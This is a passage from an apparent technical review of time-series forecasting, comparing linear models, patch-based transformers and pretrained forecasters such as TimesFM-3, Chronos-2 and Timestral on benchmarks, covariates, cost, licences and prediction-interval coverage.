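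PatchTST clearly beat the older transformers, but its margin over linear models depends on which one is used for comparison. Nie and colleagues compared it only with DLinear, which it beat by 23% on ETTh2 and 29% on ILI. Against NLinear, those margins shrink to 4% and 11%. PatchTST normalises each window and NLinear also adjusts for the window's level, so part of the advantage over DLinear probably does not come from attention. The 9% gain on Traffic is more convincing, because it holds against both linear models and comes from a large data set.

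Nie and colleagues also tested PatchTST without each of its two ideas, patches and separate channels. At 96 steps on Traffic, patches with mixed channels gave an error of 0.595, no better than FEDformer. Separate channels without patches gave 0.397, and both together gave 0.367. So most of the improvement came from treating channels separately, which the linear models already did. PatchTST applies the same weights to each channel separately, which makes it a global model.

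iTransformer (2024) makes the opposite bet, that the relations between series matter most. It turns each series' whole window into one token, as *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) describes. Attention then runs across the series, so a road sensor's forecast can draw on the other 861. A small feed-forward network turns each resulting token into forecasts for every step. There is no attention between points in time, so this design hardly answers the doubts of Zeng and colleagues about using attention for that purpose.

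Later comparisons often give every model 96 past values, a choice that *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (Abdelmalak, 2025) criticises as unjustified. In *vLinear* (2026), the average errors on ETTm1 are 0.407 for iTransformer, 0.403 for DLinear and 0.387 for PatchTST. With 336 past values, DLinear scored 0.357 and PatchTST 0.352 in the table above, so the change of setup affected the errors more than the choice of model did.

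Brachet et al. (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Through the Lens of Dynamics*, offer a structural explanation for the later transformers' success. They classify networks by where the step from past to future occurs. In their tests, networks performed better with the other layers before this step than after it, and changing weaker models to follow this order improved their forecasts.

### No consistent winner

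*Position* (2025), by Brigato and colleagues, argues that no architecture wins consistently on this benchmark. They trained more than 3,500 networks on 14 data sets, using three random seeds. They compared DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer and two newer models, TimeMixer and TimeXer, and later added iPatch, their own hybrid of iTransformer and PatchTST.

| Model | Average squared error | Average rank (1 = best) |
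|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.570 | 3.71 |
| iPatch | 0.604 | 3.07 |
| TimeXer | 0.712 | 3.43 |
| PatchTST | 0.738 | 3.50 |
| DLinear | 0.797 | 3.71 |
| TimeMixer | 2,408 | 3.57 |

iTransformer has the lowest average error but ties with DLinear for the worst average rank. TimeMixer's huge average means that its forecasts went badly wrong on at least one data set, although its rank is ordinary. Leaving out one data set or one horizon was enough to change the winner. A Friedman test, which checks whether differences in rank exceed what chance would produce, gave a p-value of 0.95. That does not prove the models equal, since 14 data sets give little power to detect small differences.

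Tuning alone can reduce error more than a new architecture does. A search over settings lowered DLinear's error on Weather at 96 steps by 15%, from 0.198 to 0.168. Brigato and colleagues found one significant difference between models, with iPatch better than iTransformer on 11 of the 14 data sets (p = 0.05). But six models make 15 pairs, so one such result would not be surprising by chance.

The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), extends the test to eight models and about 5,000 networks and reaches the same conclusion. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) goes further and calls the benchmark a "GAME" in which small numerical gains have become the goal. Researchers still publish new entries, such as *STeP-TS* (October 2026), which trains for 70 epochs on Traffic and 30 on the other datasets,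 and uses a different training loss for Traffic.

*Beyond Holistic Models* (2026) gives some evidence that a good design can be predicted. It breaks forecasting networks into components, samples 500 combinations for each of eight data sets, and uses earlier results to predict which combinations will do well on a new data set. The predictor's top five choices were substantially better than random ones. This is compatible with no design being best overall, but Brigato and colleagues could not confirm the simple rules that others had proposed. For instance, iTransformer did not improve relative to PatchTST as the series in a data set became more alike.

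### What attention can gain over linear prediction

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, studied a simplified attention that omits the exponential, on series that follow a stable linear autoregression. They proved that one layer of it always has a higher expected error than the best linear predictor. With normally distributed noise, the gap shrinks no faster than 1/n as the window length n grows. Adding layers reduces the error, but never below the linear predictor's.

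Part of this result is unavoidable, because no model can beat the best linear predictor on linear data with independent noise. But a gap remains even with the best possible attention weights, because the simplified attention computes its weights from products of noisy past values, which makes the forecast a cubic function of the data. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) shows that a similar layer can represent an autoregression exactly if its weights depend only on the tokens' positions, which makes it a linear model with fixed lags.

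The comparison also favours the linear predictor because the predictor is fitted to the one process it forecasts, whereas a global model has to forecast many. In the earlier example, where changes continue in half the series and reverse in the other half, a linear model with one lag had a coefficient near zero. Attention could use what followed similar changes in the same series to forecast a continuation or a reversal as appropriate. Attention can therefore improve most on a linear model when series differ in their dynamics and the window is long enough to show how.

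### How far the linear result reaches

The linear model is itself a neural network without a hidden layer, trained on many series at once, so these results do not show that neural networks are useless for forecasting. They are not evidence in favor of the seasonal naive forecast, exponential smoothing or ARIMA either, because Zeng and colleagues did not compare the linear model with those methods.

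The benchmark also leaves out much of what a nonlinear model could use. The linear model uses only a series' own past values, not prices, holidays or temperature forecasts. A retailer's promotions or the U-shaped effect of temperature on electricity demand would give a network more to learn. A serious five-day weather forecast would use more than a single station's past readings. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a one-layer linear model has trouble with sudden changes in a series' behaviour.

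The small number of data sets is now a weaker objection to the results for linear models. *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* used GIFT-Eval, a broader benchmark, and found that a carefully tuned linear regression beat iTransformer and Chronos Base, a pretrained forecaster. *How Good Can Linear Models Be for Time-Series Forecasting?* argues from results on eight standard data sets that tuning a linear model's window, normalisation and weight penalty closes most of the gap to larger models.

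All of these models were trained separately for each data set, so the dispute has little bearing on pretrained transformers. At 96 steps on ETTm1, *TimeBraid* (2026) lists an error of 0.273 for the pretrained model Sundial without any fitting, compared with 0.329 for PatchTST and 0.345 for DLinear. But with 336 past values, PatchTST scored 0.290 and DLinear 0.299 on the same task, so a longer input window for those two models removes most of Sundial's apparent lead.

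A linear model fitted by least squares is the sensible starting point for long horizons, with the window length chosen on validation data and at least one version that adjusts for the latest level of the series. PatchTST is worth the extra computing time mainly when there are hundreds of related series, as in the Traffic dataset. For a fair comparison, it should get the same windows and the same amount of tuning as the linear model.

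## Using a pretrained forecaster

Someone with one short series and no related ones has too little data to train most of the networks described so far. They can instead use a pretrained forecaster, whose developers have already fitted its weights to a huge collection of other series. The user supplies a history and gets a forecast, often in well under a second. This use is called *zero-shot* because the model is not fitted to the new series. It works well only if patterns learned from other series also hold for this one.

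### One forecast through TimesFM-3

Google released TimesFM-3, a transformer with 330 million weights, on 31 August 2026. Suppose a grid operator has 512 hours (about three weeks) of electricity demand data and needs a forecast for the next 96 hours. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) and *Foundation or Formula?* describe what the model does with such a history.

The forecaster first standardises the series with a version of RevIN and, if the trend is strong, also removes a straight line. It then cuts the 512-hour history into 16 patches of 32 hours and turns each patch into a token of 1,280 numbers. If each token can draw only on itself and earlier ones, attention needs 136 weights for the 16 tokens, compared with 131,328 if every hour were a separate token.

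The patches do not line up with days or weeks. A patch starts at the same hour of the day as the one three places before it, but no two of the 16 patches start at the same hour of the week, so the network has to combine parts of neighbouring patches to repeat last week's pattern.

The model next adds placeholder tokens for the 96 hours it must forecast, which cover three patches. All the tokens then pass through 20 layers, which alternate between two kinds of attention. Attention along time lets a token draw on earlier tokens of its own series. Attention across series lets it draw on other series, such as temperature, at the same point in time, and adds no information when the user supplies only one series.

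The model outputs nine quantiles for each of the 96 hours, or 864 numbers, and converts them back to the original units. Demand should fall below the lowest quantile one time in ten, and the median is the point forecast. The model produces the whole forecast in one pass, whereas earlier versions of TimesFM forecast recursively, one patch at a time.

Two years of monthly sales give the model much less history. The 24 values fill three quarters of one 32-value patch, and the software pads the rest with zeros and marks them as missing. Attention along time then has only one token of history, so any comparison between the two years must happen in the small network that turns the patch into a token. The model also receives no seasonal period, so it has to infer a yearly cycle from two repetitions.

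### Learning to fill in the future

A network needs training examples that contain placeholders to learn how to handle them. *Contiguous patch masking*, introduced with the pretrained model TiRex, hides runs of neighbouring patches and trains the network to forecast their contents. *HART* (2026), which presents a newer model, draws a random run length and probability for each training series, splits the series into runs of that length, and hides each run with that probability. *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) hides about 40% of each window when training its model.

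This wastes some data, because hiding a patch also removes it from the history for every later forecast in the same training series. *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by giving each patch two tokens, one that holds its observed values and one at which the network forecasts it. This roughly doubles the number of tokens in training.

Many recent models learn their quantiles by minimising the *pinball loss*. For an outcome y, a forecast q and a quantile level τ, it is

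ρ = max( τ·(y − q), (τ − 1)·(y − q) )

With τ = 0.9, the loss is 9 when the outcome is 10 units above the forecast and 1 when it is 10 units below. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per unit when the outcome is above the forecast and increases it by 0.1 per unit otherwise. These effects balance when the forecast is the 90% quantile, with one outcome in ten above it.

### Other designs

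The original Chronos, from Amazon, treats forecasting much like predicting text. It scales the series, rounds each value to one of a fixed set of levels, and gives each level its own token, as a language model does with pieces of words. It then predicts the next token, and repeated random draws produce a range of possible futures. A history of 512 hourly values needs 512 tokens, and the forecast cannot go beyond the highest or lowest level in the set.

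Chronos-2 uses patches instead and alternates attention along time with *group attention*. For each forecast, the user chooses the group, which can be a single series, several measurements of one system, or a set of similar products (*Chronos-2*, 2025). The main difference from TimesFM-3 is that attention along time runs in both directions, so the representation of an early patch can depend on later ones. Petralia and colleagues point out that training then has to process the history again for each new forecast origin.

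TiRex is a recurrent network, based on an extended LSTM, that processes the patches in order and has no attention along time. Its developers argue that this helps it track a changing state over long horizons. IBM's FlowState is also recurrent in a broad sense, and can handle data recorded at different sampling rates.

TabPFN-TS turns the series into a table. For monthly sales, each row is a month, with a column for sales and others such as the month of the year and a running count. To forecast one year from two years of history, the network receives 24 complete rows and 12 rows with sales missing, and fills in the missing values. Forecasters can easily add known information about the future as another column. TabPFN-TS applies TabPFN, a network for tables in general. In *TabPFN-3*, Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2026) pretrained the latest version of TabPFN entirely on synthetic data.

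### Real and synthetic training data

TimesFM-3's training data contain more than a trillion time points. Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)* lists a public collection assembled for the GIFT-Eval benchmark, Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, Google search trends up to the end of 2022, and synthetic series. The public collection has 4.5 million series from 88 data sets, though Google left out those that overlap with another benchmark, fev-bench.

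Synthetic series make up a growing share of the data used to pretrain forecasters. Petralia and colleagues put the share at 10% for Chronos, 20% for the first TimesFM, about a third for TiRex and 57.5% for Datadog's Toto 2.0. They trained their own model, Mistral's Timestral, first on synthetic series alone and then, more briefly, on a mixture of real and synthetic series.

A synthetic data generator lets developers produce conditions that are rare in public data. *TAFSUT* (Si Salem, Doroch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Huawei generator with 24 kinds of process. For example, it can repeat a random shape to make a daily demand pattern, set the pattern to zero during scheduled closures, let its amplitude drift, and then add noise or cut off values above a limit. The developers know what produced each series and can change the mix of series.

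Models trained on real data also learn patterns specific to its sources. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, found that TimesFM models had a larger advantage over Chronos models on Wikipedia page views, which make up much of TimesFM's training data, than on other data. But general forecasting skill seems to require little real data. Petralia and colleagues report that a version of Chronos-2 trained without any was only slightly less accurate than the full model.

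### How fixed weights can fit a new series

A pretrained network does not change its weights when it meets a new series, yet its forecasts adapt to that series. Take the earlier example in which changes tend to continue in half the series (a coefficient of 0.5 on the last change) and to reverse in the other half (−0.5), and let the noise be normal with variance 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a series is of the continuing kind are e^S, where

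S = z(1)·z(2) + z(2)·z(3) + … + z(T − 1)·z(T)

and the best forecast of the next change weights the two possibilities by their probabilities:

ẑ(T + 1) = 0.5·z(T)·(e^S − 1)/(e^S + 1)

After changes of 1, 1 and 2, S is 3, the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of continuation, and the forecast is 0.91. After changes of 1, −1 and 2, S is −3 and the forecast is −0.91. The formula and the last change are the same in both cases, so the forecasts differ only because the earlier changes indicate different kinds of series. A network trained on many series of both kinds can learn a close approximation to this formula and then forecast a new series without further training.

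Petralia and colleagues describe pretrained forecasters in general this way. If f stands for the process that produced the series, the ideal forecast averages over all the processes that could have done so:

p(future | history) = ∫ p(future | history, f) · p(f | history) df

The training data determine which processes count as plausible before the network receives any history. If the training data had contained only continuing series, the network would have learned to forecast a continuation even after a run of reversals. Too much random variation in the training data likewise makes the forecast ranges too wide for regular series, and too little makes them too narrow.

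### Covariates

A *covariate* is another series that helps predict the target, such as a shop's promotions. TimesFM-3 leaves known future covariates visible where it hides the target. It also joins each covariate patch to the patches that follow it, so the token for this week already contains next week's promotions. In an illustration by Jain and Sen, the forecast of ice cream sales rises by about 20% on each day with a planned promotion, because sales rose on promotion days in the past.

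Si Salem and colleagues tested how much covariates help on the 42 fev-bench tasks with covariates that change over time. They trained a separate network, called an *adapter*, to correct a finished forecast using the history and the covariates. The adapter lowered their model's MASE by 11.2% on tasks with known future covariates, but by only 1.1% on tasks where the covariates are known only up to the forecast origin. A covariate's past often adds little once the model has the target's own past. On one macroeconomic task, the adapter made the forecasts worse.

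They then applied the same adapter, without retraining, to other developers' models. The table shows MASE on the 42 tasks.

| Model | No covariates | Model's own use of covariates | Huawei's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.207 | 1.070 | 1.091 |
| t0-beta | 1.187 | 1.063 | 1.078 |
| TiRex-2 | 1.183 | 1.088 | 1.077 |
| Toto 2.0, 313 million weights | 1.252 | 1.214 | 1.121 |
| TiRex | 1.216 | – | 1.101 |

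When Si Salem and colleagues hid the covariates from the adapter, every model's MASE stayed within 0.8% of its value without the adapter, so the improvement comes from the covariates, not from the extra 50 million weights. A business that plans its prices or promotions in advance can gain more from using them as covariates than from choosing between the leading models. The gain will be smaller for a covariate whose future values are themselves forecasts, as temperature's can be.

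### Examples and fine-tuning

A user with related series can also give them to the model as examples. *Time series foundation models can be few-shot learners* (Sen and Zhou, 2025) describes how Google adapted an earlier version of TimesFM to use such examples. If the histories were joined end to end, one store's steady rise and another's steady fall would look like a single zigzag, so Google placed a special separator token after each example and continued training the model on data in this form. The model could then forecast traffic on a highway using examples from nearby highways or from the same highway a few weeks earlier.

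On 23 data sets absent from its training, the adapted model was 6.8% more accurate than the original. It was as accurate as the original was after *fine-tuning*, which continues the training separately on each data set's history. More examples improved the forecasts but made them slower.

Chronos-2 can take examples as other series in the same group, but its attention may not weight them well. Group attention compares patches at the same position in each series. This suits sensors that record at the same moments, but an example from another month may be at a different point in its cycle. *Pooling Helps, Learned Weighting Hurts In-Context* (2026) tested this by replacing the learned attention weights in the first block with equal ones, without retraining. Where the examples could not be aligned, equal weights improved the forecasts in all ten configurations, and materially in eight. A user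 who adds related series should therefore check that they improve the forecast.

Fine-tuning has a mixed record. The usual economical method is *LoRA*, which leaves each weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + B·A

If W has 1,280 rows and columns, it contains about 1.6 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the correction has 20,480 weights. Tan Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, tried LoRA with three older pretrained models on 30 data sets and found that it rarely helped. On short series it raised the error by up to 52%. Even 20,480 weights per matrix is a lot to estimate from a few hundred observations.

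Google's fine-tuning improved accuracy by about 7%, but the models, the data and probably the fine-tuning method were different, so the two results do not conflict directly. Not fine-tuning is safer for a short series. With a long history or many related series, fine-tuning is worth trying, provided that the forecaster keeps the original model unless the fine-tuned version is more accurate on validation data.

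### Do language models help?

Around 2023, some researchers built forecasters from language models that had been trained on text. They hoped that a network that could continue sentences well would also continue time series well. Tan and colleagues (2024) tested this by removing the language model from three such forecasters, or replacing it with a single attention layer or transformer block. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved, with a small fraction of the computation. The pretrained language models also did no better than the same networks trained from random starting weights.

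Tan and colleagues found that training on text added little to the three forecasters they tested. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because it does not apply to TimesFM-3, Timestral and TAFSUT, which borrow the transformer design from language models but are trained on time series alone. The study left open what training on millions of series could add.

### Current standings

Most comparisons of pretrained models use two public leaderboards. *GIFT-Eval* has 97 tasks drawn from 28 data sets, with over 144,000 series. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) has 100 tasks, 46 of them with covariates, and tests models on most of them from several forecast origins. Both divide a model's error on each task by that of the seasonal naive forecast and take the geometric mean of the ratios, so a ratio of 2 on one task cancels a ratio of ½ on another. fev-bench reports the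 result as a *skill score*, the percentage reduction in error relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

The table puts both on the same scale, with the seasonal naive forecast at 1. The figures come from Petralia and colleagues and date from 15 October 2026, except those for TAFSUT, which date from November.

| Model | GIFT-Eval, relative MASE | fev-bench, relative MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Timestral, 209 million weights | 0.658 | 0.605 |
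| t0-gamma | 0.661 | 0.620 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.667 | 0.622 |
| TAFSUT (a separate version for each benchmark) | 0.669 | 0.636 |
| Toto 2.0, 2.5 billion weights | 0.696 | 0.675 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.698 | 0.645 |
| Timestral, 5 million weights | 0.705 | 0.655 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.705 | 0.698 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.728 | 0.728 |

Timestral leads TimesFM-3 by 1.4% on GIFT-Eval and 2.7% on fev-bench. Small gaps like these can still be fairly consistent across tasks. For example, TAFSUT's error on fev-bench is only about 2% higher than that of TimesFM-3, yet it had the lower MASE on just 36 of the 100 tasks. Model size matters little by comparison, since on fev-bench the smallest Timestral beats a version of Toto 2.0 that has about 480 times as many weights.

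The leaderboard rankings also change quickly. TimesFM-3 led both leaderboards among pretrained models when it came out at the end of August, and Timestral overtook it within seven weeks. By late November, fev-bench had two newer entries, TimeH2O-v1 and ci-proto. On quantile scores, TAFSUT won fewer tasks against either of them than against Timestral, which suggests that Timestral may no longer lead fev-bench.

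For someone deciding whether to use a pretrained model at all, the gap between these models and the best classical method matters more than these differences. Both leaderboards include automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing, and Salesforce, which runs GIFT-Eval, also tested Theta. However, developers tend to publish tables that compare pretrained models only with each other and with the seasonal naive forecast, which is not always the hardest simple method to beat. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) splits GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tasks into eight categories, and in three of them a straight line through the first and last values beat the seasonal naive forecast. TimesFM-3 was still well ahead in the category where the line did best, with a relative error of 0.598 against the line's 0.805.

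A pretrained model's advantage can shrink when the baseline is stronger. The *BOOM leaderboard*, an older one from Hugging Face, covers data from monitoring computer systems. Relative to a naive forecast, automatic ARIMA had an error of 0.824 and automatic exponential smoothing 0.842, while TimesFM 2.0 and the larger Chronos-Bolt, a faster successor to Chronos, both scored about 0.725. Their errors were thus 27% lower than the naive forecast's but only 12% lower than ARIMA's. The first Toto scored 0.617, but the same team built the model and the benchmark.

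A pretrained forecaster can beat the seasonal naive forecast by a wide margin and still be less accurate than another classical method. On hourly Danish electricity data, Moghadasi and Ghaderi report a MASE of 1.443 for the seasonal naive forecast, 1.157 for TimesFM-3 and 1.045 for Theta. Measured against the seasonal naive forecast, TimesFM-3 shows a 20% improvement, although Theta's error was 10% lower than TimesFM-3's.

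### When it pays to fit a model instead

Tan Jerome and Simon asked how much history a conventional method needs before it beats a pretrained one. On each of their 30 data sets, they fitted a naive forecast, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and XGBoost (a library for gradient-boosted trees) to six amounts of data, from 2% of the history to all of it. They compared their forecasts with zero-shot forecasts from Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama.

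The pretrained models won at every amount of data on 16 of the 30 data sets. A conventional method overtook them on the other 14. On six of those it needed 5% of the history or less, and on the other eight it needed between 24 and 22,177 observations. No single conventional method usually won. Simple features of the data did not predict which group a data set would fall into.

Tan Jerome and Simon did find one rule that requires no model fitting, which is to use a pretrained model without fine-tuning if a series has fewer than 700 training observations and noticeable seasonality. Ten data sets met these conditions. When less than 20% of the history was available, the conventional methods did worse than the pretrained models on four data sets and could not be fitted on the other six. With the full history, the pretrained models were still best on six.

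The rule is plausible, since parameter estimates are least reliable when histories are short, but it was found and supported using the same ten data sets, which is a small sample. The comparison also left out Theta and combinations of classical methods, which would probably have moved some crossovers earlier. On the other hand, all three pretrained models are well behind the current leaders. For cases the rule does not cover, Tan Jerome and Simon recommend a brief pilot on 5 to 10% of the data, which takes little effort and tests the models on the actual series.

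### Computing cost

Pretrained models take a lot of compute to train but little to use. Moghadasi and Ghaderi timed thirteen methods on the same machine. The last column of the table shows how long 100,000 series would take if processed one after another at the median speed.

| Method | Median seconds per series | Time for 100,000 series |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt, small | 0.013 | 21 minutes |
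| TimesFM-3 | 0.027 | 45 minutes |
| Theta | 0.043 | 72 minutes |
| Exponential smoothing, automatic | 0.136 | 3.8 hours |
| ARIMA, automatic | 3.848 | 107 hours |

Across their seven groups of series, automatic ARIMA took a median of 54 times as long as a pretrained model. The ratio ranged from 5 on weekly series to 2,689 on hourly weather data, because searching for a good ARIMA model takes much longer when histories and seasonal cycles are long. A forecaster who can choose a small ARIMA model by hand avoids most of that search.

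The comparison with Theta is less reliable because the networks ran partly on an Apple graphics processor, which the classical software probably did not use. The largest Timestral model forecasts 3.5 series a second on a single core of a server processor, so 100,000 series would take about eight hours. The smallest model forecasts 106 a second and would take 16 minutes. On one high-end graphics processor, the same job takes 27 seconds with the largest model and 5 with the smallest. Most users therefore don't need special hardware unless they have a great many series or very long histories. With 32,768 past values, one forecast from the largest model takes 1.3 seconds on eight processor threads.

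A pretrained forecaster's energy use depends mostly on its design. In *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models on their Accuracy and Energy Consumption*, Guibert, Pasquier and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy and energy use of ten pretrained models as they forecast 64 steps from 512 past values, using Swiss weather data and data from a school. Chronos-Bolt consistently used little energy. TimesFM was the most accurate on the weather data and also used little energy, while Moirai-MoE used far more energy than others with similar errors. The same designs were efficient on both data sets, although the most accurate model differed.

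### Licences

A licence can rule out a model that is otherwise the best choice. TimesFM-3's code is free for commercial use, but Google Research released the weights under a non-commercial licence. According to LLM Reference, the licence also bars the weights from production systems, so a retailer could not download the model and use it to order stock. Jain and Sen announced that TimesFM-3 would also come to BigQuery, Google's paid data service, which may give businesses another way to use the model.

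IBM similarly restricts the research versions of its models to non-commercial use and releases the Granite versions, trained on selected data, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s newest time-series models cover a full range of enterprise prediction tasks*. Choosing a permissive licence can mean losing only a little accuracy. Granite-PatchTST-FM-r2 has a relative MASE of 0.685 on GIFT-Eval, an error about 3% higher than TimesFM-3's.

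## Matching forecasts and intervals to their use

Leaderboards usually rank forecasters by MASE, which averages absolute errors. Minimising absolute error means predicting the *median*, the value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. For a roughly symmetrical quantity such as temperature, the median is close to the mean, so it hardly matters which one is forecast. But a slow-moving product may sell nothing on most days, which makes its median daily sales zero, and a shop that stocked to that forecast would have none to sell.

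### Mean, median and quantile

Suppose that a spare part sells nothing in 70% of weeks and an average of 5 units in the others. The median is 0 and the mean is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. If every sale is of exactly 5 units, the two forecasts have these errors:

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 (the mean) | 2.1 | 5.25 |

If a product sells nothing in 70% of weeks, raising the forecast slightly above 0 increases the absolute error in those weeks and reduces it in the other 30%, so 0 is the best forecast by that measure. Squared error penalises large misses more heavily, and its average is lowest at the mean, here 1.5 units a week. Weekly means also add up to the mean of total sales, which is not generally true of medians. Over twelve weeks the mean forecasts total 18 units, the expected sales, while the medians total 0.

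A shop deciding how many units to stock may need neither the median nor the mean. Its costs follow the pinball loss, which adds τ for each unit of demand above the forecast and 1 − τ for each unit below it. If a lost sale costs nine times as much as a leftover unit, then τ = 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, and the cheapest stock level is the 90% quantile. If the size of a sale is 1 plus a Poisson number with mean 4, that quantile is 6 units. The best forecast of the same demand is therefore 0, 1.5 or 6, depending on the use. With τ = 0.5, the pinball loss is half the absolute error, so the best forecast is again the median. To score a set of quantiles, researchers average the loss over the quantile levels and forecast steps, often dividing by the error of a naive forecast, as in MASE.

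### Intermittent demand

Demand with many zeros is called *intermittent*. *Foundation or Formula?* simulates the example above, among other processes, with sales in 30% of periods and the same distribution of sizes. The table gives the range of results for 12-period forecasts across four history lengths, from 24 to 200 periods. RMSSE is the counterpart of MASE for squared errors. *Periods in stock* treats the running total of forecasts minus demand as a stock level and sums it over time, so a large negative number means persistent shortages.

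| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Periods in stock | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 | −91 to −81 | – |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 | −81 to −74 | 0.288–0.325 |
| Chronos-2, median | 0.681–0.750 | 0.776–0.808 | −81 to −76 | 0.290–0.323 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of its nine quantiles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 | −10 to −4 | 0.288–0.325 |
| Mean and quantiles of the history | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 | −13 to −3 | 0.282–0.314 |
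| ARIMA, automatic | 0.924–0.996 | 0.698–0.765 | −12 to −3 | 0.341–0.380 |

The all-zero forecast had the lowest MASE at every length. TimesFM-3's median beat the best general-purpose classical method by 22 to 26% on MASE, but only because it was also close to zero. A shop that used the median to decide how much to order would be out of stock most of the time. Using the mean of TimesFM-3's nine quantiles removed nearly all of the bias, so the bias came from using the median rather than from the predicted distribution.

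The quantiles of the past values, which need no model, still had a slightly lower pinball loss than TimesFM-3's quantiles at every length. This process favours using past values directly, because each period's demand is independent of the last and the distribution never changes. A network would have more to learn from real demand that responds to seasons or promotions.

### How forecasters produce intervals

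An 80% *prediction interval* runs from the 10% to the 90% quantile. Its *coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside it, which should be 80%. Classical methods usually assume normally distributed errors and calculate the interval for k steps ahead as

ŷ(T + k) ± 1.28·σₖ

Here σₖ is the standard deviation of the error at horizon k. The forecaster estimates σ₁ from past errors, and the model determines how σₖ grows with k. For a random walk, σₖ = σ₁·√k.

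Demand for the spare part has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so the interval runs from about −1.8 to 4.8 units. Demand cannot be negative, so it never falls below the lower limit, but it exceeds the upper limit in 17% of weeks instead of 10%. The interval's overall coverage of 83% still looks acceptable. Automatic ARIMA's measured coverage on this process was 84%. Anyone using one end of an interval should therefore check how often outcomes fall beyond that end.

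The estimate of σ can also be wrong. A model that overfits has past errors that are too small, which makes its intervals too narrow. A sudden shift in the history inflates the estimated variance, which makes the intervals too wide. On simulated series whose level jumped before the forecast origin, the 80% intervals of every classical method covered at least 97% of outcomes, while TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and covered 83 to 89%. In a more extreme failure, Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that automatic exponential smoothing diverged on spiky Wikipedia traffic and produced negative quantiles for page views.

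Pretrained networks get their quantiles in four ways, according to *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026):

| Output of the network | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of a distribution | Lag-Llama, the first Toto | The true distribution may have another shape |
| Probabilities for fixed ranges of values | Chronos, TabPFN-TS | Limited resolution |
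| The quantiles themselves | TimesFM, Chronos-2, TiRex | Usually only the levels used in training |
| Random sample paths | Sundial | Quantiles must be estimated from the samples |

TimesFM-3 outputs no quantiles below 10% or above 90%, so a user who needs a 95% interval has to get it some other way. Separately predicted quantiles can also cross, so that the 60% quantile, for example, falls below the 50% one. This happened at 32 to 46% of steps on the intermittent series and almost never on the others. Sorting the quantiles restores their order.

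The kind of output seems to matter less than its flexibility. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) attached different output layers to the same pretrained networks. Quantiles, a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution and a mixture of distributions gave very similar calibration. A normal distribution did worse and made the intervals too wide. In all these designs, an interval's width depends on what the network learned from other series, and nothing guarantees that the new series is as predictable as those.

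### Why two studies of coverage disagree

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that, on real data from 2026, pretrained models' intervals were mostly too narrow and classical models' intervals mostly too wide. The table summarises the coverage of 80% intervals across their seven groups of series.

| Method | Average | Lowest group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai 2.0 | 71% | 66% | 74% |
| Chronos-2 | 72% | 65% | 76% |
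| TimesFM-3 | 74% | 69% | 79% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 75% | 65% | 82% |
| ARIMA, automatic | 85% | 72% | 96% |
| Exponential smoothing, automatic | 88% | 80% | 95% |
| Theta | 89% | 83% | 97% |

This split has exceptions, although they describe it as consistent across every domain. TimesFM 2.5 covered 82% on daily Wikipedia traffic, and ARIMA covered only 72% on weather and 74% on electricity.

In the simulation, by contrast, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered 81% of outcomes on average. Part of the difference comes from averaging, because coverage ranged from 58 to 92% across the 36 combinations of process and history length, and the overly high and low values offset each other. Averaging cannot explain the whole difference, though, since coverage was too low in all seven groups of real data.

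The more important difference is probably that a simulated process follows the same rules after the forecast origin as before it. Real series can change, and an interval learned from calmer behaviour does not allow for that. The test on real series also used a single origin, 1 January 2026. The hourly groups were forecast 48 hours ahead, so their coverage depends on New Year's Day and the day after, when electricity demand is unlikely to be typical. Every pretrained model had its lowest or second-lowest coverage on electricity.

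Other real data suggest that neither family has a fixed bias. On 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, *Foundation or Formula?* reports coverage of 76% for TimesFM-3, 78% for ARIMA and 72% for Theta. On 101 US macroeconomic series, coverage was 84% for TimesFM-3 and 91% for ARIMA. Theta's wide intervals in the 2026 test may come largely from spikes in the Wikipedia histories, which would inflate its estimated variance just as a jump in level does. Its coverage was 93 to 97% on the three Wikipedia groups, but 83 to 87% on the other four.

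### Longer horizons

Adler and colleagues measured calibration by comparing each quantile level with the share of outcomes below that quantile. For the five pretrained models they tested, the average gap was near or below 5 percentage points on five of six data sets, and on several of these it remained that small even 64 steps ahead. ARIMA and N-BEATS were generally worse calibrated, with intervals that were too wide.

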